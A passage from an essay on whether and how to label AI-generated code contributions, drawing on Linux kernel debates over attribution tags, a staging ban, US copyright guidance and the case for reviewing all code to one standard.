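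Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the tag was already useful for many patches. Another participant in the thread wanted a signal for how to review a patch and had no interest in statistics. According to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, the compromise was to ask for this information in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches. That helps the person reviewing the patch now, but someone tracing a fault years later will find it harder to connect the letter to a particular line.

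Some rules ban AI-generated work instead of only requiring its disclosure. The Linux kernel's staging area, which holds code that isn't yet up to the project's standards, now rejects AI-generated patches, according to Linux Magazine's *NEWS* (2026). To enforce a ban like this, maintainers must decide whether each patch is AI-generated, and they will usually have only the submitter's word and their own impression as evidence.

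US copyright registration also depends on attribution. LPAR quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people who include AI-generated text in a larger work should claim only the portions a human wrote. They may also claim the creative selection and arrangement of the parts. LPAR warns that without AI tags nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence, which relies on copyright. That seems too strong, partly because the law is unsettled and partly because a tag on a whole patch never showed which lines a human wrote.

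The applicant for registration is also in a much better position than a reviewer to tell which passages came from the model, because an author who kept a record while working can consult it. A detector's guesses would be a poor basis for a legal claim about particular passages.

### Reviewing everything alike

If origin predicts defects poorly and labels are often wrong, a project could review all code to the same standard. One engineer in Khojah and colleagues' study reached this view during the session, saying "I need to review it all quite carefully anyway". Under a single standard, nobody would be falsely accused, and authors would have no reason to hide their tools.

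Equal treatment also avoids giving reviewers false confidence in unflagged code. A reviewer who reads only the 48 flagged lines of the payments file skips 20 of the model's lines and 132 of the programmer's, any of which may be faulty. The kernel's guidelines require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, whatever its origin, and allow maintainers to reject work from those who can't. A reviewer can test this by asking the contributor a question about the code.

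The main objection to an equal standard for all code is that reviewers don't have time to read everything carefully. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners write about reviewing, quotes people who say that models have greatly increased the amount of code while the number of reviewers has stayed the same. A kernel reviewer stepped down from memory-management work over the time lost to poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. With too few reviewers, an equal standard may mean that all code is read superficially.

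Reviewers who try to treat all code equally may also fail. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions* report that polished AI code lowers their attention, while scepticism leads them to review in more depth. They also find that such code often arrives without a design rationale, because nobody formed the intention behind it and there is no one to ask. Knowing that a model wrote a change could therefore help even if AI code has no more defects than human code, because it would prompt the reviewer to ask for the missing explanation. A sentence from the author about the whole change is enough for that, and labels on single lines add little.

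A team with limited time has reason to set priorities, but not necessarily by whether a person or a model wrote the code. It can give more time to code that could do the most damage, or to large changes with few tests, and it can observe these properties directly. Software can also make it easier to treat all code equally. The kernel project has begun to run several leading models on each patch, which Posch says is meant to weed out false findings by any one model. Every patch then gets the same first review regardless of who or what wrote it, and the maintainers can spend their time on the problems this finds, as long as enough of those problems are real.
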